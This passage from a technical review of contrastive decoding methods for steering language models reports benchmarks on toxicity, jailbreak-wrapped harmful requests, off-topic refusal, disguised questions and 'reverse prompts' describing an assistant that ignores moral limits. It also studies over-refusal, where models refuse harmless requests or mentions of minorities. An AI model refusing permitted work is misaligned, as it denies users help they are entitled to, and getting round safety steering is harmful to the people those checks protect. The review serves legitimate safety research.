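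Gender bias falls until about w = 1.5 and then rises again. Overshoot is a likelier explanation than the one Pei and colleagues propose, that stronger guidance corrupts the model's predictions. The measure compares only female and male pronouns, so gibberish tokens would not affect it. Occupations that guidance has already balanced continue past the midpoint, and eventually they outweigh those still approaching it. If each unit of w multiplies the odds by the same factor, "mechanic" reaches a female probability of about .75 at w = 2, and "salesperson" about .83.

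Steering toward a description breaks down sooner. Another test used OPT-6.7B to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, with a prefix announcing a very negative opinion. A sentiment classifier checked whether the continuations were negative.

| w, steering toward the prefix | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 56.0 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 64.7 |
| 1 | 63% | 68.4 |
| 1.5 | 61% | 73.1 |
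| 2 | 47% | 88.3 |
| 3 | 41% | 129.8 |
| 4 | 48% | 194.4 |

At w = 3, guidance had lost its advantage over the plain prefix. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the paper gives two success rates for the plain prefix, 31% in the main results and 41% in the appendix. These should match, since PREADD at w = 0 is by definition the same as adding the prefix. The paper does not explain the gap, which is too large to be sampling noise in 1,000 reviews.

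Pei and colleagues report that text tends to degenerate when the magnitude of their parameter α exceeds 2.5, mostly when steering toward a description. On the common scale, this threshold is w = 2.5 for steering away and w = 1.5 for steering toward, so steering toward has a lower limit than their single figure suggests. They attribute the degeneration to nonsensical tokens whose probability the contrast inflates, as in the three-token calculation in the theory section.

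As a remedy, PREADD proposes cutting off improbable tokens before applying the contrast, by keeping either a fixed number of the most likely tokens or the smallest set that covers a given share of the probability. This does the same job as a plausibility threshold. The PREADD experiments sampled from the full vocabulary, so their results show how the method behaves without this protection.

### When guidance changes a correct answer

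Most uses of a language model depend on accuracy, but tests of toxicity and tone have no correct answers. In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on standard benchmarks. Their positive condition was the full prompt and their negative condition was little more than its last token, so the method amplified whatever the rest of the prompt contributed. The table gives accuracy without guidance and at w = 0.5.

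| Model | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32.6%, 44.6% | 5.5%, 6.5% | 51.6%, 50.5% |
| Pythia-12B | 70.4%, 80.6% | 33.4%, 32.1% | 65.0%, 63.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | 73.6%, 81.3% | 56.0%, 52.7% | 67.1%, 65.5% |
| LLaMA-65B | 79.1%, 84.0% | 73.3%, 71.8% | 77.4%, 76.1% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which readers can guess only if they have read the whole passage. Guidance suits this task well because it favours words that the passage makes more likely. With guidance, LLaMA-7B beat the 77.9% scored by PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

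TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to. All 15 models in the study did worse on WinoGrande with guidance. On TriviaQA the smallest models gained slightly, but every model with 2.8 billion parameters or more lost accuracy. Sanchez and colleagues do not know why accuracy falls on some tasks. The losses are only a few points, but they occurred at half the strength PREADD used and with no unwanted behaviour in the negative condition.

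Accuracy can also fall while answers remain properly formatted. Two models, with 30 and 65 billion parameters, answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, writing out their reasoning first. With slight guidance, more responses ended in a properly formatted answer and more were correct. Under strong guidance, the answers stayed well formed but more of them were wrong, so an operator who checked only the format would not notice the decline.

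Guidance showed a similar limit in program writing. CodeGen-350M, a small Python-writing model, solved 11.0% of test problems on its first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at w = 0.1 and 8.6% at w = 1. With 100 attempts per problem, the share it solved fell at every strength, from 22.0% without guidance to 17.6% at w = 1, because it now failed every attempt at some problems it had occasionally solved without guidance.

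This loss of variety corresponds to the bunching that the theory predicts for images. Sanchez and colleagues measured it directly using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates that probability on a few. Across about 33,000 prompts, guidance reduced the average entropy of Falcon-7B's predictions from 5.4 to 4.7. Instruction training lowers entropy to a similar level but favours largely different tokens from guidance.

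In French-to-English translation, guidance lowered the quality of mT0, which had already been trained on prompted tasks, even at w = 0.05, but it improved two models without such training. Giving one of those two a single worked example raised its baseline, and guidance then made its translations worse. Guidance seems to help most when a model's output depends too little on its prompt, and it may have little left to amplify once training or examples have fixed that.

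In the paper's best-known result, human evaluators showed a 75% preference for guided answers from the chatbot GPT4All-J. The positive condition was a system prompt with a request for a particular style, such as a sad response. The negative condition was the default system prompt, which had a request for an appropriate response. The prompts were otherwise identical, so the contrast isolated the requested style.

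The researchers combined 25 system prompts with 46 user questions and collected 611 votes from 71 people, who did not know which answer was guided. At a guidance strength of w = 2, voters thought the guided answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons. They thought it fitted the user's question better in 52%, so relevance did not suffer at that strength, though it began to decline at w = 3. The votes covered six strengths, so the 75% figure probably rests on about 100 votes.

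That experiment is good evidence that guidance can strengthen a style that a weak chatbot tends not to follow. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the default system prompt does not describe an unwanted behaviour and nobody tested whether the chatbot avoided one.

### Chat models trained to follow instructions

Developers now train chat models extensively to follow system prompts, which often contain safety rules. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether guidance still helps such models follow the prompts, using a positive condition with the system prompt and a negative one without it. Adding a plausibility threshold of 0.1 brought modest further gains.

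The tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a version of it that the researchers had trained further on examples of obeying and disobeying system prompts. The figures are pass rates in percent.

| Test | Llama 3.1, w = 0 | Llama 3.1, w = 1 | Further trained, w = 0 | Further trained, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests, many conflicting with the rules | 51.9 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Unrelated tasks as distraction | 63.3 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 83.9 |
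| Precise formatting rules | 66.6 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Guarding a password (TensorTrust) | 55.4 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| Games and security rules (S-RuLES) | 62.3 | 60.7 or 63.3 | 85.3 | 84.4 or 86.1 |

S-RuLES has two figures, one for leaving out the whole system prompt and one for leaving out only its rules. The original model improved most at ignoring distractions and following formatting rules. The change on handwritten requests was well within the margin of error. Guidance made almost no difference to the further-trained model, which did better on every test without guidance than the original model did with it. This fits the translation results, in which guidance also did little for models that already responded well to their prompts.

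The tests check whether a response obeys the rules. Mu and colleagues did not measure fluency separately, although an incoherent response would fail many of the checks. Performance changed little between strengths of w = 0.3 and w = 1, so an operator would not have to tune w precisely within that range.

For steering away from an explicit description of bad behaviour, the most extensive recent test comes from Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*. They pair an instruction to behave well with an instruction to behave badly, and give each token the score

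log p_pos − γ × log p_neg

subject to a plausibility threshold. Multiplying this score by 1 + w, with w = γ / (1 − γ), turns it into the formula for the tilted distribution without changing the order of the tokens. The setting γ = 0.5 therefore ranks tokens as w = 1 does.

One experiment tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on SafeEdit, a set of 1,350 harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a model's safety training. A classifier judged whether each response was safe. The fluency score is based on n-grams, which are short runs of words, and a higher score is better.

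| Model | Safe responses, without and with guidance | Fluency, without and with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 41%, 97% | 7.0, 7.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12%, 95% | 7.5, 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 18%, 76% | 8.0, 6.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 10%, 39% | 7.7, 7.1 |

These gains are far larger than PREADD's, but they vary greatly. The same method at the same strength left 3% of responses unsafe on one model and 61% on another. Fluency fell on three of the four models.

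A model that refused every request would score perfectly on the safety test, and Bi and colleagues did not test whether guided models also refuse permitted requests. The safety test also did not include a model given only the good instruction, so the results don't show whether the effect comes from the contrast or from that instruction alone. Re-tests of ROSE, a similar safety method, address this second limitation.

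The paper's tests of helpfulness do compare contrast with ordinary prompts. The model had to answer from a passage containing a false statement instead of from memory. On one dataset, Llama 2 gave the passage's answer 43% of the time by default, 75% with a well-worded prompt and 76% with contrast. For Llama 3, the best ordinary prompt scored 74% and contrast 73%. Contrast was better at reducing answers from memory, which Llama 2 gave 15% of the time with the well-worded prompt and 6% with contrast. On Mistral and Qwen2.5, contrast did better than the best prompt on both measures, so its advantage over prompting depends on the model and the measure.

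Bi and colleagues tested three strengths on Llama 2. In the table, helpfulness is the average share of answers that followed the passage, honesty is the average score on multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, and safety is the average over four variations of the SafeEdit test.

| γ | Equivalent w | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 77.3 | 39.6 | 83.3 |
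| 0.5 | 1 | 78.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 70.5 | 44.9 | 85.3 |

All three scores were highest at w = 1. Even the safety score fell at w = 4, so raising the strength in response to unsafe output may produce more of it.

Their test of the plausibility threshold fills the gap PREADD left. They counted how often the output contained either the passage's answer or the model's memorised answer, since output with neither is probably nonsense.

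| Model | No guidance | Guidance with threshold | Guidance without threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79% | 78% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 86% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 92% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 90% | 62% |

Without the threshold, guidance ruined between a quarter and a half of the answers at a strength where PREADD's text remained mostly readable. This may be because two opposed instructions produce more extreme differences in the model's predictions than adding or removing one descriptive sentence does. A strength that is safe for one pair of prompts may not be safe for another without a threshold.

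### Why "do not" fails, and whether contrast avoids the problem

Unlike OPT-6.7B, a chat model usually obeys a simple prohibition, so a negated instruction is the obvious, simpler alternative to guidance. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied when such instructions fail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model was told to answer 2,500 questions in one word without using a specified word, for instance to name the capital of France without using "Paris". Rana collected 16 answers to each question and compared the failures with the banned word's probability when the instruction was absent.

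| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that used it despite the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 44% |

The ban is least reliable for the words that the model is most likely to use without it. Among words with an initial probability of at least 0.8, the ban reduced that probability by an average of 0.90 when the model avoided the word and 0.19 when it did not. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since the model is unlikely to use a word whose probability has fallen that far. But initial probabilities were almost the same in both groups, so they alone do not explain the difference.

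Naming the banned word can also raise its probability. This happened in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes, and was typical of failures with words that were unlikely to begin with. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) examines the same effect but measures the probabilities of single-token English words, not complete responses.

Rana found that failed and successful bans on a word differed in the last six of the model's 28 layers. There the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately, pushed toward the forbidden word in every case, but more strongly in failures. The attention layers pushed against it, but more weakly in failures. A popular explanation is that the model attends to the forbidden word and overlooks "do not". But the word received more attention than "Do not" in 93% of successes as well as 90% of failures, so this pattern can't be what makes the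 ban fail.

To check that these late layers matter, Rana replaced their activations with those from a run without the ban. Where the ban had worked, this undid the suppression and raised the word's probability by up to 0.38. Where the ban had failed, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had been promoting the word. In most failures, therefore, the suppression was too weak or absent, and in a minority the ban made the word more likely.

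Rana did not test contrastive guidance, but the formula shows which of these failures it could repair. Suppression that is merely too weak is the easiest to repair, because guidance multiplies it. The extra suppression needed can be small. In an example from Bi and colleagues, a passage said that the official language of France is English. An instruction to follow the passage cut the lead of "French" over "English" from about 7.1 to 0.5 in logits, but the model still answered "French". Guidance at w = 0.08 would have closed the gap, using the prediction before the instruction as the negative condition.

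Rana's high-probability failures need stronger guidance. On average, the ban lowered the forbidden word's probability from 0.94 to 0.86. If the prediction with the ban is the positive condition and the one without it is the negative condition, guidance would lower the probability to about 0.71 at w = 1 and 0.49 at w = 2. In the 27% of failures where the ban raised the probability, this guidance would raise it further. Mu and colleagues used the same setup, with the rules only in the positive condition. About half of their handwritten requests came with a list of banned words, which may help explain why guidance had so little effect.

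PREADD describes the unwanted content only in the negative condition, so it avoids the backfiring that Rana observed. But it still has trouble suppressing words that the model is nearly certain to use. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.94 under the plain question, text that encourages the word can raise that probability only slightly. Suppose it rises to 0.99 and the relative probabilities of the other words stay the same. Guidance at w = 1 then reduces the probability of "Paris" only to 0.71.

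The plausibility threshold removes even that effect. At the usual setting of 0.1, it excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Once the unwanted word's probability exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91, every alternative is excluded and the model must choose that word at any guidance strength. Lowering the threshold would allow alternatives, but also some of the nonsense it is meant to exclude. Contrast is therefore better suited to avoiding qualities such as an abusive tone, where the model usually has several acceptable words to choose from, than to blocking a particular name or fact that the context makes almost certain.

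## Side-effect studies: what else gets suppressed

Steering a model away from one behaviour can also suppress acceptable behaviour, for three main reasons. The description may be so vague that it covers more than the operator meant. The model may have learned to associate the unwanted behaviour with something harmless, such as a dialect or the word "kill", so that even a clear description suppresses both. The guidance strength may also be high enough to damage unrelated abilities.

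The remedy depends on the cause. If the description was too vague, a more precise one should restore what was wrongly suppressed, even at the same strength. If the strength w was too high, lowering it should restore the lost abilities while keeping much of the intended effect. Side effects from learned correlations are harder to correct, because lowering w weakens the intended suppression along with the side effect.

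### Confining a model to one subject

Companies often deploy a language model for a single purpose, such as scheduling medical appointments, and want it to decline everything else. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, using 21 single-purpose agents. Each agent is an ordinary chat model with a long system prompt that sets out its role, what it may and must not do, how to resist manipulation and what to say when a request is out of scope.

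The test uses three kinds of question. Permitted questions fall within the agent's subject, and all three annotators had to agree that each one did. Off-topic questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Disguised questions are the same MMLU questions, which another language model has rewritten to look on-topic. A good agent accepts the permitted questions and refuses the other two kinds.

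Dong and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test, with 2,100 permitted and off-topic questions, to see whether guidance keeps agents on topic. They call the guidance strength "system prompt strength". They used the agent's own system prompt as the positive condition and a default prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", as the negative condition. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

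| w | Permitted questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% | 17.6 |
| 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% | 49.9 |
| 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% | 49.0 |

Guidance made the agent much better at refusing off-topic questions, but at w = 2 the agent also refused more than half of the questions it was meant to answer. Dong and colleagues' table shows that acceptance fell in all five models at both increases in guidance strength. This contradicts their statement that acceptance "remains stable or even increases" as strength rises, and they later concede that this form of contrast often works by refusing too much.

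The combined score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates, so it is low whenever either is low. It barely changes between w = 1 and w = 2, although the share of legitimate users turned away rises from about a quarter to more than half. An operator who tuned w by this score alone would miss that increase.

Acceptance probably falls because the default prompt describes no particular fault. The contrast therefore amplifies every difference between the agent's prompt and an ordinary assistant's, including the general wariness that a long list of prohibitions creates. Suppose the model would refuse a permitted question with probability 0.20 under the agent's prompt and 0.02 under the default one. The odds of refusal are 0.25 and about 0.02, a ratio of roughly 12. At w = 1 the guided odds are 0.25 × 12, or about 3, so guidance raises the probability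 of refusal from 0.20 to about 0.75.

### Naming the unwanted behaviour

Dong and colleagues also tried a negative condition that explicitly describes the fault, such as an "overly helpful assistant" that answers every question regardless of its role. Each cell in the next table gives the percentages of permitted questions accepted, off-topic questions refused and disguised questions refused, in that order.

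| Model | No guidance | Default prompt, w = 2 | Explicit description, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53, 66, 35 | 25, 86, 62 | 78, 53, 26 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 89, 33, 45 | 75, 59, 67 | 94, 50, 35 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90, 52, 18 | 73, 79, 43 | 94, 67, 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99, 18, 1 | 44, 81, 30 | 96, 63, 5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80, 50, 14 | 61, 77, 30 | 94, 55, 13 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the explicit description removed nearly all of the collateral suppression. At w = 3, the agent accepted 96.2% of permitted questions and refused 62.8% of off-topic ones. The default contrast reached a similar refusal rate at w = 1 but accepted only 72.5% of permitted questions. Since the explicit description preserved acceptance at three times the strength, the default contrast's vagueness caused more of the loss than steering strength did.

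The explicit description did much less against disguised questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 4.8% of them, against 30.4% with the default contrast at w = 2. The other four models refused fewer disguised questions with it than without any guidance. These figures contradict Dong and colleagues' claim that the explicit description is particularly useful on such questions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it also lowered the refusal of ordinary off-topic questions from 65.5% to 53.4%, so adding it to keep the agent on topic would have made the agent stray more.

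These results reflect a trade-off between precision and coverage. An explicit description is precise because it amplifies the model's existing distinction between permitted and forbidden questions. If the model classifies a disguised question as permitted, guidance won't block it. The default contrast covers more because it raises the chance of refusal for almost all requests, including those that nobody thought to describe.

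But the extra refusals that come with wider coverage can fall on the wrong questions. At w = 2 with the default contrast, Llama-3.1-8B refused 56% of permitted questions and only 30% of disguised ones. The disguised questions evidently looked more like ones the agent should answer than many of the permitted questions did. Qwen-2.5-7B and Olmo-3.1-32B also refused permitted questions more often than disguised ones.

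The content of the negative prompts may explain why acceptance rose in four models. By the odds calculation above, guidance can make a model answer a permitted question more often only if the model refuses that question more often under the negative prompt than under the agent's own prompt. A negative prompt that merely asks for too much help should not increase refusals. However, Dong and colleagues say they took their negative prompts from OffTopicEval, and in a separate experiment Lei and colleagues had used reversed policies that told the agent to reject permitted questions and answer off-topic ones.

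Steering away from a reversed policy would push the agent to answer anything that looks permitted, including disguised questions. The four models whose acceptance rose are also the four that refused fewer disguised questions, as this explanation predicts. But Dong and colleagues quote only one negative prompt, and it mentions only excessive help, so the explanation remains a guess.

Wording also mattered in earlier work by Schick and colleagues. When they replaced their full descriptions of unwanted text with a list of keywords, the unwanted behaviour fell by less, even at twice the strength setting, and the model became worse at predicting ordinary text.

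An operator might get better results from an ordinary prompt. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each user's question telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B, refusal of off-topic questions rose from 70% to 98% and refusal of disguised ones from 4% to 85%, while acceptance fell by about one point. On Gemma-3-27B, the same sentence cut acceptance from 74% to 37%. Prompting can therefore cause collateral suppression, as contrastive guidance can. Neither group compared the two methods on the same model.

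The trade-off also depends on how well the model recognises a disguised question. In tests by Lei and colleagues in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, then a leading model, without steering accepted 99.8% of permitted questions and refused 95% of both other kinds.

### Abilities lost at high strength

Dong and colleagues also asked models to play a student who was either good or bad at mathematics. Guidance helped with the bad student, which is hard for models to play because their training rewards correct answers. In that role, Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91% of the problems without guidance and 11% with guidance at w = 2. But the good student also solved fewer problems with guidance.

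| Accuracy as the good student | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0% | 89.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 96.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 89.0% | 88.0% | 81.5% |

In all five models, most of the loss came between w = 1 and w = 2, which suggests that the steering was too strong. The choice of negative condition may also have contributed. The default assistant is good at mathematics, so steering away from it could amplify whatever the model associates with being a student, including mistakes.

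A test of formatting rules, such as writing at least 300 words without a comma, gives cleaner evidence because nothing in the contrast relates to incompetence. All five models followed the rules more accurately at w = 1 than without guidance. At w = 2, four did worse than without guidance. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 71.8% without guidance, 80.3% at w = 1 and 76.7% at w = 2.

Dong and colleagues recommend starting with a strength w between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only if the model still ignores its prompt. That range suits formatting, but Llama-3.1-8B had already lost 26 points of acceptance on OffTopicEval at w = 1. They found that strengths between 1 and 2 worked best for behaviour that conflicts with a model's training, such as refusing to help, but the side effects were also largest in that range.

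### Guidance against over-refusal

Safety training can cause over-refusal, in which chat models refuse harmless requests, typically ones like how to kill (stop) a Python process. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, traced such refusals to individual words. They asked models to classify sentences as safe or unsafe, then estimated each word's contribution to the classification by combining the attention the word received with the prediction's sensitivity to that attention. A word such as "kill" contributed about equally in dangerous and harmless sentences, and a system prompt emphasising safety increased its contribution.

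This is a learned correlation, and a clearer request does little to remove it. Shi and colleagues used contrastive guidance to counteract it in a method they call Self-Contrastive Decoding, or Self-CD. The model makes one prediction with a safety-emphasising system prompt and one without it. With z for logits, the published formula is

z_safe − α × (z_safe − z_plain)

which can be rearranged as

z_plain + (α − 1) × (z_plain − z_safe)

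The plain prompt is therefore the positive condition and the safety prompt is the negative condition, with w = α − 1, so the method steers the model away from caution.

On a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, eight models refused an average of 37% with the safety prompt, about 21% with no system prompt and 5% with Self-CD. Half of the improvement could therefore be achieved by removing the safety prompt, without contrastive decoding. The best strength was w = 1.5, where Llama 2 7B refused 10% of the questions. At w = 2, its refusals rose again to 17%.

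That rise is odd, because a stronger push away from caution should reduce refusals further. Damaged text may explain it, since Self-CD has no plausibility threshold. A later study found that a similar method without one often produced ungrammatical fragments, which made its refusal counts unreliable.

Shi and colleagues compared answers to dangerous questions with and without Self-CD and judged them almost equally safe. The later study *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the method on three newer models and found larger side effects. Each model's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from over 99% to between 91% and 95%. On one set of 100 malicious requests, Llama 3 8B refused 99 without Self-CD and 85 with it. Ratings of its general usefulness also fell, mainly because its answers became less helpful and less thorough.

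Qi and colleagues argue that a fixed push can't serve both safety and helpfulness. Pushing every response toward refusal, as the safety method ROSE does, blocks more harmless requests, while pushing them all away from it lets more malicious requests through. Their alternative, Adaptive Contrastive Decoding (AdaCD), chooses the direction separately for each of the first ten tokens of a response, where the model usually commits to answering or refusing.

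At each of these tokens, the model makes one prediction under the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and one with no system prompt. The difference between them shows which tokens express refusal. The software then checks two things:

- whether the most likely token under the refusal prompt is also the most likely one without it
- whether the model's highest probability without the prompt is at least 90% of its highest probability with it

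If both conditions hold, the model was probably going to refuse anyway, and the software raises the probability of the refusal tokens. Otherwise it lowers them. AdaCD adds or subtracts a rescaled difference of probabilities instead of multiplying by a ratio, so its strength setting cannot be converted to w.

The figures below are averages over Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

| Method | Harmless requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
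|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Fixed push toward refusal | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Fixed push away from refusal | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| Self-CD | 21.7% | 93.1% |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.6% |

AdaCD lowered over-refusal by about 10 percentage points with no loss of safety on these requests. The comparison also supports the argument about fixed pushes, although the harm from pushing away from refusal depends on the method. With the refusal prompt, a plausibility threshold and only ten guided tokens, the fixed push did better than Self-CD on both measures, but models guided this way still complied with about five times as many malicious requests as the unguided models did.

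The usual plausibility threshold would have hindered this method. When asked how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, Qwen3 8B gave a 61% probability to "I", the start of a refusal, and 0.87% to "Kill", the start of an answer. A threshold of 0.1 would exclude "Kill" because it removes every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, which here means below about 6%. Qi and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01, which moves the cutoff to about 0.6% and keeps "Kill".

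The switching rule relies on the model's initial tendency to answer or refuse, so it can't correct a confident mistake. If a model strongly tends to refuse a harmless question, AdaCD pushes it further toward refusal. This may be why Gemma 2 still refused 63% of the harmless requests in the hardest set, down from 79%. The reverse error could be more serious. If a malicious request is worded so that the model tends to answer it, the rule makes refusal even less likely. The tests give little information about that case because most of their malicious requests were direct ones that the models already refused almost every time.

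### Names of groups and dialects

Models associate other features with harm besides alarming words. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that many refused harmless text because it mentioned a minority. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with about 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same dataset. The closely related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

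These refusals come from training, not from contrastive guidance, but guidance that amplifies a model's tendency to refuse would probably amplify them too. Across the 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones was close to zero, so frequent refusals of harmless prompts don't indicate better protection. Airavata, for example, refused 41% of harmless requests in one benchmark and still complied with 12% of harmful ones.

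Two studies from 2021 documented the problem in methods for making language models less toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2, all of which relied on comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. One trained the model further on non-toxic text, one adjusted its internal activations with a toxicity classifier, and one used a classifier to choose the least toxic of ten outputs. The fourth, GeDi, combined GPT-2's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the labelled comments, so it is the most similar of the four to contrastive guidance.

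Xu and colleagues measured how well each detoxified model predicted non-toxic tweets. With the activation method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets mentioning minorities. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on African-American English, and the gap widened as detoxification got stronger. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English without detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest tested setting.

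Human raters saw a similar pattern when they compared text generated by each method with continuations from plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Quality fell further for prompts in African-American English, and all the detoxified models tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse and many toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on this data learns to treat both the dialect and the names of groups as signs of toxicity.

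*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found much the same in a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its main side-effect tests used models trained only on text that an automatic classifier had scored as non-toxic. The model trained without this filtering predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but those trained with it did worse on the text about women. Filtering also worsened predictions more for African-American English than for white-aligned English, and more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans.

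Raters found the filtered model's writing almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as before. Even a test of how well a model predicts text can miss such a loss, as Welbl and colleagues proved. If an output filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the average loss per token of an n-token text by more than

−ln(ε) / n

Loss here is the negative log-probability the model assigns to a text. A filter could make 100-token texts about women a hundred times rarer while raising their loss per token, which was normally about 2.4, by at most 0.046. A large increase in loss is good evidence of collateral suppression, but a small one does not rule it out.

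Contrastive guidance needs no labelled data, so it avoids annotators' mistakes, but it relies on whatever the model associates with the description. PREADD's shift toward female pronouns for nearly every job, for example, came from a description that didn't specify it. If a model associates a dialect with toxic text, a description of toxic text will make it predict that dialect more often, and guidance will suppress the dialect.

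Even a weak association could have a large effect, because dialect affects many words in a passage. Suppose each of ten dialect words is 1.5 times as likely with the toxic description as without it, while their standard equivalents are equally likely either way. At w = 1, guidance divides the odds of each dialect word by 1.5. Ignoring the rescaling at each token, the odds of the whole passage being in dialect fall by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, at w = 1 and by a factor of more than 3,000 at w = 2.

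Xu and colleagues expected methods that steer with prompts to have the same bias, but did not test any. Recent evidence on chat models complicates this prediction. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two models the same sensitive topics while varying how the user's identity appeared. Some prompts stated the identity, as in "I'm a Black male", and others gave the instructions in African-American or Singaporean English without stating it.

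Stating a Black identity made refusals more common, while using a dialect lowered them to nearly zero, but the answers to dialect prompts were more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. In these models, the safety behaviour seems to depend more on explicit words than on how someone writes. The dialect appeared only in a short instruction that the researchers drafted with a language model's help, so everyday speech might have a different effect. If the result holds more widely, amplifying such a model's caution would mostly affect people who state their identity, and dialect speakers would still receive more negative answers.

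### Behaviours that change together

In activation steering, too, a vector intended to change one behaviour often changes others. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that suppressing refusal in this way consistently made models more sycophantic, or more inclined to flatter and agree with the user. Steering against some kinds of invented facts had few side effects in most cases, but in two models it caused large swings in implicit bias and political views. The intended change was unrelated to politics, so defining the target more carefully would probably not have prevented this.

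*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures these links by steering one behaviour at a time and recording the change in 67 behaviours. The researchers first find how strongly they can steer each behaviour without degrading the text. This separates the effects of learned correlations from those of excessive strength, since the changes they then record are unlikely to be symptoms of general damage.

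Side-effect studies use test conversations in which each behaviour could appear. Many tests of contrastive guidance don't. Toxicity prompts written only in standard English can't show whether guidance suppresses a dialect, and harmful requests alone can't show whether a model refuses harmless ones.

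## Re-tests: does the contrast cause the reported gains?

A guided language model usually differs from the unguided one in several ways. Besides the subtraction, it may have a new system prompt, a plausibility threshold or a different rule for picking tokens, and any of these could raise its safety score. Only control experiments can separate their effects. The most useful ones test ROSE, a safety method for chat models, and a group of methods meant to stop models from describing things that are not in a picture or recording.

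### ROSE and its reverse prompts

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, contrasted two system prompts. The positive condition was Llama 2's standard safety prompt, which asks for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The negative condition, or reverse prompt, described a dishonest assistant that must obey every command and ignore moral and legal limits. With z for logits, the score of each token is

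z_pos − α × z_neg

The software picks the token with the highest score and applies no plausibility threshold. As with PromptCD, w = α / (1 − α). Zhong and colleagues set α to 0.5 for written answers (w = 1) and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions (w ≈ 2.3).

Accuracy rose with strength until α = 0.7 and had dropped by α = 1.1. The conversion may explain the drop. At α = 1, w is infinite and only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the score. Above α = 1, if each of two tokens has the same probability under both prompts, the less likely token gets the higher score.

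The tests covered ten models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The largest gains came on Alpaca, an early chat model without separate safety training. ChatGPT scored the written answers, giving higher scores to safer ones.

| Model and method | DangerousQA | HarmfulQA | XSTest, unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, safety prompt | 69.0 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
| Alpaca-7B, ROSE | 76.5 | 75.5 | 88.0 |
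| Alpaca-13B, safety prompt | 71.5 | 60.3 | 74.5 |
| Alpaca-13B, ROSE | 85.0 | 74.3 | 85.5 |

The baseline in this table includes the safety prompt. Without any system prompt, Alpaca-7B scored 25.0 on DangerousQA. The safety prompt therefore added 44 points, and the contrast added another 7.5.

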